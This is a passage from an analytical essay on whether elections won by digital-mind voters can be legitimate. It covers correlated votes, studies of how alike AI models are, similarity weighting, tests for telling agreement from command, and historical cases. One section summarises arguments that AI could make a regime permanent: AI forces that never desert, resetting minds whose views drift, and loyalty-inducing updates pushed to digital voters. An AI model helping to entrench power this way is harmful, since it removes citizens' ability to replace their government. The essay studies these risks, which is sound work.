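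A thousand identical ballots could result from shared judgment, shared origin or shared command, and the ballots alone don't show which. The islanders agreed through shared judgment, because they weighed the same facts and reached the same answer. Recent copies of one mind might agree through shared origin, because they reason the same way even if they never speak to each other. Voters under shared command do what somebody tells them and change their votes when that person changes the order.

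### Penrose's coin-tossing electorate

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out how much power a small united group has when everyone else votes at random. Suppose 100 million voters each toss a coin to choose between two parties. If a vote for one party counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, the total is the first party's lead. Each vote has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The variances of independent votes add up, so the total has a variance of 100 million. The typical lead is the square root of that, or 10,000 votes.

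If a bloc of 20,000 voters who always vote together joins the electorate, it loses only when everyone else leans the other way by chance by more than 20,000 votes, twice the typical lead. On a bell curve, that happens about 2.3% of the time. So the bloc, with roughly one vote in 5,000, wins about 98% of elections.

*⿻ Voting*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and others, compares independent votes to voices in a noisy room, where hundreds of unrelated voices blur into a hum and one slightly louder voice stands out. On Penrose's assumptions, 10,000 independent votes have about as much influence as 100 votes that always go the same way.

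If people voted as independently as coin tosses, a company could buy control of a large country's government for the price of running 20,000 minds. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model against real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. Under that model, percentage margins should shrink with the square root of the electorate, so a state with 100 times as many voters should have margins a tenth as large. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins in the larger states were only slightly smaller. The best-fitting curve had an exponent of −0.16 instead of the predicted −0.5, which means that 100 times as many voters cuts the typical margin only by about half. Elections to US legislatures and national elections in Europe showed the same weak relationship.

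This happens because voters respond to the same events. A recession or a scandal moves millions of people in one direction, so their votes don't cancel out. Gelman and colleagues confirmed this by removing the national swing from each presidential election and grouping congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin-tossing predicts.

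The first calculation becomes more realistic if it uses leads from real elections. In US presidential elections from 1988 to 2024, the lead in the popular vote was typically about 5%, which among 100 million voters is five million votes rather than 10,000. With leads of that size, a bloc of 20,000 would be on the winning side about 50.2% of the time, and it would need about ten million members to win 98% of the time. So a judge has little reason to worry about a few thousand digital voters who agree, unless the result was extremely close. The company's 60 million digital voters are a concern because they outnumber all the humans together.

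### Fifty million voters with the information of a hundred

Gelman's objection also means that human voters are not independent of each other, so a judge comparing electorates needs to measure how far from independent the voters in each are. Statisticians use the average correlation between pairs of voters, written *r*. It is 0 if knowing how one person voted doesn't help you predict how another did, and 1 if the two always vote alike.

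The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of a single vote. If there are *N* votes with an average correlation of *r*, the variance is larger: (*v*/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose average would be just as steady:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

If 50 million voters have a correlation *r* of only 0.01, their effective number is 50,000,000 / (1 + 49,999,999 × 0.01), or about 100. They carry roughly as much independent information as 100 people who never influenced each other and had nothing in common. Doubling the electorate to 100 million wouldn't help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here.

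Human electorates also have a low effective number by this formula. If a typical lead in an American election is 5% of the vote, the effective number is 1/0.05², or 400. An electorate of digital voters with a correlation of 0.01 would be four times as correlated as the American one. That difference is real, but much smaller than the fall from 50 million to 100 makes it seem.

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows why the information in votes might matter. It assumes that one of two options is objectively better and that each voter independently has a better-than-even chance of picking it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The table applies this to 50 million voters who are each right 51% of the time, assuming that the size of the shift caused by whatever they have in common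 follows a bell curve.

| Average correlation | Effective number of voters | Chance that the majority picks the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 million | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0025 (similar to US voters) | 400 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 54% |
| 1 (always vote alike) | 1 | 51% |

Political scientists have since relaxed Condorcet's assumption that voters are independent. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991) and later work, Krishna Ladha showed that a majority can still be right more often than its average member if the correlation between votes is low enough. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Pivato proved that a suitable voting rule still gives the right answer in a very large society if the average covariance between voters, a measure closely related to correlation, becomes small as the population grows.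 Population growth might meet this condition if it brings in people with new experiences, but copying one mind over and over does not.

In *Jury Theorems*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it was never realistic to expect a large majority to be almost certainly right, because voters share evidence and some evidence is misleading. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, adding jurors won't save him. Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe what happens when voters copy an opinion leader. Suppose each voter is right with probability *p* but follows the leader with probability *f*. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the right answer only by ignoring him and then judging correctly, with probability (1 − *f*)*p*. The majority of a large electorate is likely to be right despite the leader's mistake only if this is above one half, so *f*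 must be below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters who are right 60% of the time, the limit is one in six. Digital voters could easily exceed it if most of them trusted the same news service, or if a developer sent all of them an update.

Correlation between votes affects the wisdom of a result, but has much less to do with anyone's right to take part. In the jury theorem, voters are a means of finding the right answer, but Dietrich and Spiekermann note that an election may instead be meant to represent people's views fairly. A woman who votes exactly as her sister does adds no information to the count, but she pays taxes and can go to prison, and she has as much claim to a say as her sister. Someone who agrees with Arneson that governments earn their authority by governing well should trust a highly correlated electorate less. For Christiano, who cares about equal say, correlation matters only if the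 votes coincide because a single person controls them.

The average correlation between votes can't show whether anyone controls the result. Imagine that five million of the 50 million voters belong to one lineage and always vote together, while the other 45 million toss coins. The lineage wins every time. A random pair of voters both belong to it 1% of the time, so the average correlation is 0.01 and the effective number of independent votes is 100. A mild tendency for all 50 million to react to the same news could produce the same figures without anyone controlling the result.

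The correlation is also hard to measure from one election, because a single result might be a fluke. A judge would need several elections, or mock ballots on many questions from a sample of volunteers.

### How alike AI models are

There are no digital voters, so nobody has measured how correlated their votes are. Researchers have found that current AI models closely resemble one another, even models from rival companies.

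*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Accurate models agree whenever both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that they reach answers in similar ways. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

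Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This matters for a digital electorate because presumably only highly capable systems would get the vote. The team also found that a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong, though the team knew of no public statement connecting the two. A judge who relied on company names to decide which voters were related would have treated these two as unrelated.

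In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues had models rank job applicants and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, so the firms' choices were not independent even though they used different software.

The 60% agreement rate describes shared errors on hard exam questions, and political choices may be less alike, so putting it into the formula gives only an illustration. The rate covers two fifths of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If we treat that as a correlation of 0.4, even a very large number of different models would count as only 2.5 independent voters. At a tenth of that correlation, 50 million digital voters would still count as only 25.

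Open-ended requests are closer to politics in one respect, since they have no correct answer to converge on. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

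*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) weakened this evidence without overturning it. The original study used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In a new sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt made responses more diverse.

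Neither team asked humans to do the same tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that did, and it found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Digital voters built from models like today's and given the same information would probably vote more alike than humans do. No one knows how much ten years of separate experience would make them differ, but the effect of prompts on variety suggests that it could be a lot.

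### Giving less weight to similar voters

If similar voters carry less information, the law could give them less weight. Penrose proposed such a rule for countries in a world assembly, with votes proportional to the square root of population. Under a square-root rule, a lineage of a million copies would have 1,000 votes, more than if the whole lineage shared one vote. A company could get around this by training 1,000 separate minds and copying each 1,000 times. Each lineage would then have about 32 votes, for a total of nearly 32,000.

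The rule also has a weak foundation. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) explains that the rule assumes voters within each country decide independently. Gelman and colleagues concluded that because voters don't decide independently, giving each country votes in proportion to its population is basically fair.

The Plurality chapter suggests a more flexible version called correlation discounting. An election office would estimate which social ties make people vote alike, then reduce the combined weight of voters who share them. This is meant to reward coalitions that cut across old divisions. The chapter acknowledges that the method needs an identity system that records people's connections. For a national election, that would mean an official register of who worships, works and socialises with whom, which a future government could badly misuse.

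Gitcoin, a platform that subsidises open-source software and other public goods, already uses something similar. It previously used quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the total. A hundred people who give $1 each attract $10,000 under this formula, while one person who gives $100 attracts no subsidy. Large coordinated groups could therefore drain a limited pool of money, and anyone able to copy donors could drain it faster. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) proposed versions that resist collusion. A later design gives less weight to support from people who are already connected. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds had used this design since its introduction, and that it had distributed over $4 million.

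They also interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds, six of whom complained that the old formula favoured the most popular projects. People will accept a discount for similarity when sharing out grants, but in an election the most popular candidate is supposed to win.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes the most precise method, designed for news feeds that someone floods with near-identical posts. If a feed picks posts at random, an attacker who adds 9,900 variations of one message to 100 existing posts gets 99% of the attention. The method uses a measure of distance between posts to link every pair closer than some cut-off. It puts posts with exactly the same links into one group and gives each group an equal share of attention to divide among its members. It repeats this for a range of cut-offs and averages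 the results. This limits the attacker's total share to an amount that depends on how varied the new posts are, not on how many there are.

An attacker can raise the ceiling only by making the posts genuinely different. That is good for a news feed, because readers see more variety, but it creates a loophole when the method is applied to voters. Suppose an election office compares minds on 100 yes-or-no traits, such as liking jazz, fearing heights and being loyal to the company's party. Exact copies match on all 100. If the company keeps every copy loyal and sets the other 99 traits at random, any two copies match on only about half their traits and look unrelated, but they all vote for the company's party.

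The office could respond by comparing only traits that affect how people vote, but it would then be giving votes less weight simply because the voters agree. If the measure treated supporters of the same party as alike and supporters of different parties as unrelated, the method would give each of two parties half the total weight. A candidate who won 90% of the vote would tie with one who won 10%, which would end majority rule for human voters as well as digital ones.

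Requiring recent copies to share a vote for a time avoids this problem because it depends on records of copying rather than on opinions, though it still doesn't cover separately trained minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, which could justify a shared vote.

### Churches, unions and parties

Digital voters could object that humans often vote in blocs and their votes still count in full. About four in five white evangelical Protestants who voted in the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 chose Donald Trump. Many heard the same sermons and watched the same news channels, but no court would count their ballots at half value. A rule that reduced the weight of voters who resemble each other fails the same-rule check, because it would also apply to married couples and small towns.

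I find no good answer to this as an objection to similarity weighting.

A test for command is still possible, because human institutions have long distinguished between members who agree and members whose votes somebody else casts. In the Labour Party, a British trade union's delegation could once cast hundreds of thousands of votes as a block, including those of members who disagreed. In 1993 the party gave union members individual votes in choosing its leader. The unions could still recommend a candidate, but each member could ignore the recommendation.

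American union members often vote against their union's endorsement. Most large unions endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, yet exit polls found that only a little over half of voters in union households chose her. Unions have to persuade their members to support the candidate they endorse, and sometimes they fail.

### Telling agreement from command

To tell whether members of a bloc agree or are following orders, a judge could ask whether they are able to vote against the bloc, and whether some of them do when the reasons for their vote change.

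A digital voter is free to defect only if its ballot is secret and it is safe from punishment, which is not the case while its party owns its hardware. Even when voters are free to defect, a bloc that never loses a member might be obedient or might have good reasons to stay together. To tell which, the judge has to see whether members defect when those reasons weaken.

In the mock election where the company changes sides, an examiner could also vary the evidence about a candidate and give different members different evidence. The results would probably depend on why the members had voted alike.

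| Why the votes coincide | Everyone sees strong new evidence against the candidate | The leader changes sides without giving a reason | Members see different evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared judgment | Many switch, though not all | Few switch | Votes split |
| Shared origin | Nearly all switch, or nearly none | Few switch | Votes split according to the evidence |
| Shared command | Few switch | Nearly all switch | Votes stay together |

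Voters who follow a leader may be trusting its judgment rather than obeying orders. A voter with little time, for example, may sensibly trust a union that has been right about wages for twenty years. The examiner could test for the difference by having the leader recommend something plainly bad for the members, such as a law allowing their employer to delete them. Members who trusted the leader's judgment would start to doubt it, while members under command would vote for the law.

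The number of defectors needed to change the result depends on the margin. In the invented election, five million of the company's party's 60 million voters, about 8%, would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. If mock elections showed that a broken promise or a corruption scandal would drive away a tenth of its voters, the party would have to keep earning their support. If nothing drove away more than 1%, the party could ignore both them and the humans.

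A company that expected this test might build in some dissent, for instance by making 3% of its voters support the opposition. The examiner should therefore track dissent over time, because real dissent grows when the party behaves badly and shrinks when it governs well, whereas a fixed quota stays near 3%.

Copies that respond to reasons, but always in the same way, are harder to judge. A million of them might support a party for years and then all abandon it over the same scandal. Their agreement adds little evidence that the party deserved to win, but nobody is giving them orders, and discounting their votes would penalize them for thinking alike.

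## Checking whether the result can be reversed

Copies that would all desert a party over the same scandal can hold it to account only if it has to face them in another election. In 1991 the political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". Losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (Przeworski, 2024) gives the example of Americans who thought George W. Bush's election in 2000 was a disaster and his re-election was worse, but who could still hope to win in 2008. Humans who had just lost to a digital majority would want to know whether they could also hope to win a later election.

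In *Classifying Political Regimes* (1996), Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues applied Przeworski's definition of democracy to 141 countries. They looked for elections that the incumbent might lose, whose winner takes office, and after which the losers can compete again. Nobody can confirm all of this while the same party keeps winning, so they added an alternation rule. Once a party has governed for more than two terms, the country counts as a democracy only if that party eventually loses an election and leaves.

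Until a party loses an election, the rule cannot distinguish a popular party that would leave office peacefully from one that holds elections only because it is sure to win. *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) calls the two "observationally equivalent". Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 until they lost in 1993, and then left office. Malaysia's ruling coalition did badly in 1969, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution. Cheibub's and Alvarez's teams both used these outcomes to infer how each party would have behaved earlier, which Alvarez and his co-authors admit is a leap. Malaysia's coalition lost an election in 2018 and also left office.

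Botswana was the standard doubtful case. It held regular multi-party elections with little repression and no obvious fraud, and the same party won all of them after independence in 1966. Both teams coded it as a dictatorship and warned that this might be a mistake. In 2024 the party lost. *Seismic change in Botswana* (Motseta, 2024) reports that President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the final count, though he had expected to win. *The Decline of the Botswana Democratic Party* (Review of Democracy, 2026) says the defeat was hard to predict. Anyone judging in 2023 whether voters could remove Botswana's government would have been guessing.

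Cheibub and his co-authors count a change of government only if the incumbent loses under the same rules that brought it to power, including the rules on who may vote. Giving digital minds the vote changes those rules, so even a country whose parties had alternated for a century would have to meet the test again. That could take a long time. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski 2014) covers about 3,000 elections since 1788 and finds that the first change of party took nine elections on average, or 36 years if elections are held every four years. The next took only 3.4 elections. Przeworski thinks incumbents leave more readily once they have seen a rival do so, because they no longer expect prison or exile. A digital party that took office after a human government stepped down would have seen a rival leave, so the habit of stepping down might carry over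 to the new rules.

A judge who can't wait could look at the size of the majority. Alvarez and his co-authors calculated that the chance of a change of government was only about 12% where the ruling party held more than two thirds of the seats. A majority that large is a warning sign rather than proof, since Fidesz had one in Hungary when it lost in 2026.

### Four kinds of reversal

People who want to reverse a digital majority's victory may want to replace the government, change the constitution, end digital voting, or make humans the majority of the electorate again. An election can replace the government, but amending a constitution often takes a two-thirds vote. Ending digital voting requires a repeal in which digital voters would have a say. A vote cannot restore the earlier balance between humans and digital minds unless the number of humans grows or the number of digital minds falls.

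Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and 10 million digital voters, and the number of digital voters doubles every year, far slower than the monthly doubling in the first section. After *t* years there are 10 × 2^*t* million digital voters. They equal the number of human voters when 2^*t* = 10, which is after about 3.3 years. If the law giving digital voters the vote took effect just after an election and the next election came four years later, humans would already be in the minority at their first chance to reconsider the law.

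Requiring a two-thirds vote for constitutional amendments would barely help. Digital voters reach two thirds of the electorate when they outnumber humans two to one, which takes one more doubling, or one more year. A three-quarters requirement would add about seven months to that. A two-thirds requirement could also work against humans. If the constitution guaranteed digital voting and removing the guarantee took a two-thirds vote, humans would have to act within 2.3 years, while they still made up two thirds of the electorate.

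The balance of numbers between humans and digital minds is the hardest to reverse. If digital growth stopped after ten years, a human population growing by 1% a year would need about 465 years to catch up. The alternatives are to delete digital minds, which may be killing, or to take away their votes.

Outnumbered humans could still be on the winning side. Let *H* be the number of human voters and *D* the number of digital voters, and imagine a party that every human supports. If it also wins a share *s* of the digital vote, it has a majority when *H* + *sD* is more than half of *H* + *D*. Rearranging gives:

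*s* > 1/2 − *H*/(2*D*)

| Years after the start | Digital voters | Humans as a share of the electorate | Digital support needed by a party that every human backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 90.9% | None |
| 2 | 40 million | 71.4% | None |
| 4 | 160 million | 38.5% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 640 million | 13.5% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 2.56 billion | 3.8% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 10.24 billion | 1.0% | 49.5% |

The share of digital voters that a party popular with humans needs to win approaches one half but never passes it. If digital voters split fairly evenly, such a party can win, and governments can keep changing indefinitely. If only a tenth of digital voters would ever support that party, it loses every election after about 3.6 years, however many humans turn out.

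A change of government doesn't show that human voters caused it. Suppose the lead among digital voters varied as leads in American presidential elections do, with a typical size of 5%. After ten years, that lead would be smaller than the total human vote of 100 million in about 15% of elections. Humans could decide only those elections, even if they all voted the same way. If they split 60 to 40, their net 20 million votes could decide about 3% of elections. After fifteen years, even a united human vote could decide only one in 200.

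Human influence would therefore depend mostly on whether digital voters' parties wanted human votes. Parties do court small groups when elections are close, but humans would be expensive to court. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a day's upkeep for a human might run a digital mind for a year. If so, a party that promised stipends could support 365 digital voters for what it would spend on one human. Humans would do better if many digital voters cared what happened to humans, because a party that neglected humans would then lose digital votes as well.

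### Algeria's cancelled election

On 26 December 1991 Algeria held the first round of its first multi-party parliamentary election. According to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights in Algeria Since the Halt of the Electoral Process*, the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS) won 47.5% of the vote and 189 of the 231 seats settled that day. (Journal of Democracy's *Election Watch* (1992) gives 188.) The FIS led in about 140 of the 199 remaining districts, and winning 98 of them would have given it the two-thirds majority needed to ratify constitutional amendments. On 11 January the army forced the president out, and the next day a military-dominated council cancelled the second round.

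Algeria's human rights minister, Ali Haroun, defended the decision on French television, saying the FIS would use elections to gain power and then stop holding them. The party's own statements were mixed. Its deputy leader, Ali Belhadj, had complained that if Berbers, communists and everyone else could speak, the country would become a battleground of ideologies. Its acting leader, Abdelkader Hachani, told an Italian newspaper that several parties would be free to exist, within the framework of "our own values". The FIS had run more than half of Algeria's municipalities since 1990. Its councils had closed bars and segregated beaches, but Human Rights Watch knew of no gross violations of fundamental rights by them.

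Human Rights Watch accepted that halting an election can be right, because even a freely elected government must not violate fundamental rights. But it said that anyone who halts one must publicly show a clear, imminent and substantial threat to rights that no emergency can suspend. It concluded that Algeria's rulers had offered only speculation. The president would have kept wide powers, including the sole authority to propose constitutional amendments, so a FIS parliament could not simply have voted to abolish elections.

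The cancellation led to a civil war that killed perhaps more than 100,000 people. Nobody can know whether the FIS would have held another election. The men who stopped the party feared it would not, but they themselves held no parliamentary election for more than five years. *Algeria*, a human rights report from the eve of the June 1997 elections, notes that unelected officials still governed the country at every level except the presidency. Przeworski accepts that voters might knowingly choose a party that would end democracy, but he asks "who is to decide that we are committing suicide?"

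A judge facing a digital majority would struggle to apply the requirement that the threat be imminent. If the electorate is doubling every year, the danger to humans may look speculative at one election and be irreversible by the next. But a judge who could act on forecasts alone could cancel an election to keep the likely winner out, as the Algerian army did in 1992, and a human government about to lose could always produce such a forecast. The best course is to demand stronger evidence, such as a law the winning party has drafted to postpone elections, or a refusal by its digital officials to hand over power in a simulated defeat.

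### Northern Ireland's permanent majority

A democracy can also go without a change of government even when every election goes ahead. When Northern Ireland gained its own parliament in 1921, about two thirds of its people were Protestants, most of whom wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. Most of the Catholic minority wanted a united Ireland. The Unionist Party won between 32 and 40 of the 52 seats in each of the twelve general elections held before Britain suspended that parliament in 1972, according to the online archive ARK. In 1933, 33 of the 52 members won their seats unopposed.

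Rigging explains less of this than one might expect. The government abolished proportional representation for the 1929 election, and nationalists accused it of drawing the new single-member seats to hurt them. According to ARK's account, that accusation is hard to substantiate, and the real targets were Labour, the Liberals and independent unionists, who might have split the Protestant vote. Local elections did have heavily gerrymandered boundaries, and only ratepayers could vote in them. But in parliamentary elections, nationalists would have lost under almost any fair system, because nearly everyone voted on the question of the border and unionists outnumbered nationalists two to one.

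*The Nature of the Minority Question in Northern Ireland* (The Myth of Homogeneity, 2020) describes the outcome as one-party rule with "permanent exclusion of the minority". By most accounts, the only bill the Nationalist Party got through parliament was a 1931 act to protect wild birds. Unionist governments didn't need Catholic votes, and they favoured their own supporters in housing and public jobs. Catholics could do something for themselves where they controlled a council. The *Cameron Report*, from Lord Cameron's official inquiry, found that mostly Catholic Newry had made a largely successful effort to deal with its housing problem. Newry still had a serious disturbance in January 1969, as protest over civil rights spread.

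A judge reviewing the election of 1921 could have foreseen much of this without waiting fifty years to apply the alternation rule. The census gave the size of each community, and the campaign showed that voters were divided along community lines over one question. The same kinds of facts would be available after a first digital victory. If digital and human voters had split over taxes or foreign policy in roughly the same proportions, power would probably change hands in later elections. If the campaign had been about whether humans should keep their property, and almost every digital voter had been on one side, the judge should expect that side to keep winning, as in Northern Ireland.

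Elections did not end the unionist majority in Northern Ireland until the population had slowly changed. Unionist parties lost their majority in the assembly in 2017, and the 2021 census found more people of Catholic than of Protestant background. The change took a century, in a population where neither side could double in a year.

### When permanent losing defeats legitimacy

Christiano's exception for persistent minorities follows from his view that a vote should treat people as equals. People who lose every vote live in a world arranged to suit others, and it is hard to see how that respects their equality. He distinguishes this from tyranny, because a majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well and still never accept the minority's own idea of good treatment.

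The legal scholar Lani Guinier reached a similar view through American voting-rights cases. *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) describes a Chicago high school where white students outvoted black students on the prom music, until the black students held their own prom. Guinier thought a majority earns the losers' cooperation when its membership shifts, so that people who lose today can expect to win later.

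Some groups that always lose elections have no valid complaint. A party that wants to ban cars may lose for a century because few people agree with it, and its members can join another party. Slaveholders had no right to a turn at governing after abolition. The complaint is stronger when people can't leave the losing group, when votes follow group lines whatever the issue, and when the losses affect central parts of their lives. Humans can't leave their group, at least until someone can copy a brain into software. We don't yet know whether humans and digital minds would vote as opposing groups, and a single election might not settle the question.

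A judge should look for signs that humans have power, such as parties changing their policies to win human votes, or close results that would have gone the other way if humans had voted differently. How often humans get what they want is a poor measure, because even if digital opinion had nothing to do with human opinion, the option that most humans preferred would still win about half of all two-way votes. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this kind of success luck and distinguished it from power.

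Guinier favoured cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. In a legislature of 100 seats, a united group needs more than 1/101 of the voters, or 0.99%, to guarantee itself one seat. After ten years of doubling, humans would have 0.97%, which is slightly too few, and fair representation would give them at most one seat.

A veto would give a losing minority more protection. Since 1998, contested decisions in Northern Ireland's assembly have needed either majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of all members, including at least 40% of each group. A neutral version could give any group that had lost nearly every vote for ten years a veto over decisions affecting its vital interests. But a company could create a small lineage of stubborn dissenters to qualify for the veto, and humans could get one only after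 ten years of defeats.

Christiano's exception is also awkward for a court to apply. On his view, a government that keeps humans in permanent opposition loses some of its authority over them but may keep full authority over the digital citizens who had a real share in choosing it. A court, however, must either let the winner take office or refuse. It could perhaps let the winner govern on condition that humans keep control of some of their own affairs, as Newry's councillors kept control of housing.

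### How AI could make a result permanent

Until now, even regimes meant to last forever have ended, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, said in 1969 that he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up". After he died in 1975, his chosen successor helped dismantle the regime, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution in 1978.

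In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. A regime could store a detailed record of its goals, with enough backup copies to correct any error. It could consult AI systems that understood those goals whenever a new situation arose, and restart them from their original versions if their views drifted. AI police and soldiers with the same goals would not desert. If no foreign power could defeat it, such a regime might last for millions of years.

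The winner might also need only one term in office to make its hold on power hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession. At that pace, a four-year term would contain more than forty years' worth of progress, so it is urgent to know who controls the forces that would have to remove a defeated government. Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous AI security and military forces only if several parts of society jointly supervised them. If the winner alone commands such forces, its promise to hold elections gives little assurance that it would leave office after losing one.

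A government could make itself permanent without cancelling elections. Bostrom and Shulman worry about changes to a mind's motives that also remove its desire to undo them. Suppose the new government offers digital voters a free update that makes them more loyal to their country and also makes them trust the government, and most accept it. Elections continue with secret ballots and an honest count, but the governing party always wins because most voters no longer want to replace it.

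Bostrom and Shulman suggest that saved earlier versions of a mind could review and veto such changes. Before an update spread, an independent office could wake copies that voters had saved before the election, show them what the update did to a few volunteers, and ask whether they approved. This would protect voters who had started out with open minds, but not those a company had made loyal from the beginning, since their earlier selves would approve of more loyalty. It could also hold people to opinions they had outgrown for good reasons.

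Humans might want some things to be permanent too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable protections, and AI systems could enforce those as reliably as they could enforce a dictatorship. The test should therefore depend on what the winner makes permanent. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, so voters can still remove future governments. A law that gives one party permanent control of the army or of voter creation takes that power away from voters, whether the party is human or digital.

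### The comparison with women's suffrage

Advocates of digital voting can fairly answer the objection that it can't be reversed by pointing to women's suffrage, which was also irreversible in practice and was not a takeover. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a 1959 referendum and accepted it by a similar margin in 1971. After that, men could not have taken the vote back without a referendum in which women also voted, yet nobody thinks this makes Swiss governments since 1971 illegitimate.

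The reply succeeds against any test that requires the old electorate to be able to take the new votes back, because people who can vote only while others permit it are not equal citizens. But the other kinds of reversal were still possible after women gained the vote. Britain's Conservative government gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, making them a majority of the electorate, and lost office at the next election. Women had not voted as a bloc. Creative Centenaries' *Focus On ... Majorities* reproduces a newspaper report of a 1921 meeting in Coleraine, in Northern Ireland, where the speaker urged women to vote for Unionist candidates, as Unionist men did. Men also remained close to half of all voters, so no party could ignore them.

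Expanding an electorate can also hurt the government that does it. Przeworski notes that Silvio Berlusconi's government let Italians abroad vote in the 2006 election, evidently expecting to benefit, but the new votes helped defeat it. A company that gave its digital voters real freedom would run the same risk.

South Africa is a harder comparison, because its old electorate did become a small and permanent minority. White voters approved negotiations to end apartheid in a 1992 referendum, although white people were only about an eighth of the population. The African National Congress then won every national election for thirty years before losing its majority in 2024, as Motseta's report on Botswana mentions. White South Africans could not have reversed the change, and few people think they should have been able to. In return, they got protection from the interim constitution, which included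 a bill of rights and guaranteed cabinet seats for five years to any party that won at least 5% of the seats in parliament.

So a result is not illegitimate just because the grant of votes is irrevocable or one group is permanently outnumbered. But British women and black South Africans, like the former slaves in 1868, had a claim to vote all along. The number of black South Africans also did not double in the year after the 1994 election. If a quota on creating voters kept the human and digital populations about equal, and digital voters were as divided as British women were in 1929, the comparison with women's suffrage would be close. If the digital population doubled every year and voted as a bloc, humans could expect a worse position than white South Africans had in 1994.

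## Can a rule that applies to everyone exclude every digital majority?

A neutral rule can't exclude every digital majority without excluding human majorities too. Some people would prefer a rule that excludes every digital majority, no matter how slowly it grows or how much its members disagree.

### The neutrality argument

1. A neutral test judges an election by properties such as who created the voters, how independently they vote and how fast their number has grown. It never asks whether they are human.
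2. A usable test must pass at least some elections that human majorities win. Otherwise no government would be legitimate.
3. For any human majority that passes, there could be a digital majority that has every tested property to the same degree.
4. A neutral test gives the same verdict on any two majorities that have the tested properties to the same degree.
5. So every usable neutral test would pass some possible digital majority.

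Most of the argument depends on step 3. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters, and each year 800,000 of them die and as many young people turn eighteen. Its hospitals learn to scan a dying person's brain and run it on a computer. The law allows one emulation per person, at human speed, on hardware that the emulation owns and that blocks further copying. It also lets each emulation keep the dead person's vote. If everyone who dies chooses emulation, the electorate grows by 1.6% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after. Digital voters equal human voters in number after a little over sixty years.

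This electorate would do about as well as a human one on every test so far. Its voters weren't created to win an election. They formed their opinions over whole human lives, and they include socialists, conservatives and people who never voted. A judge who rejected their first victory would have to reject human victories with the same features, or else admit that they objected to the voters being digital.

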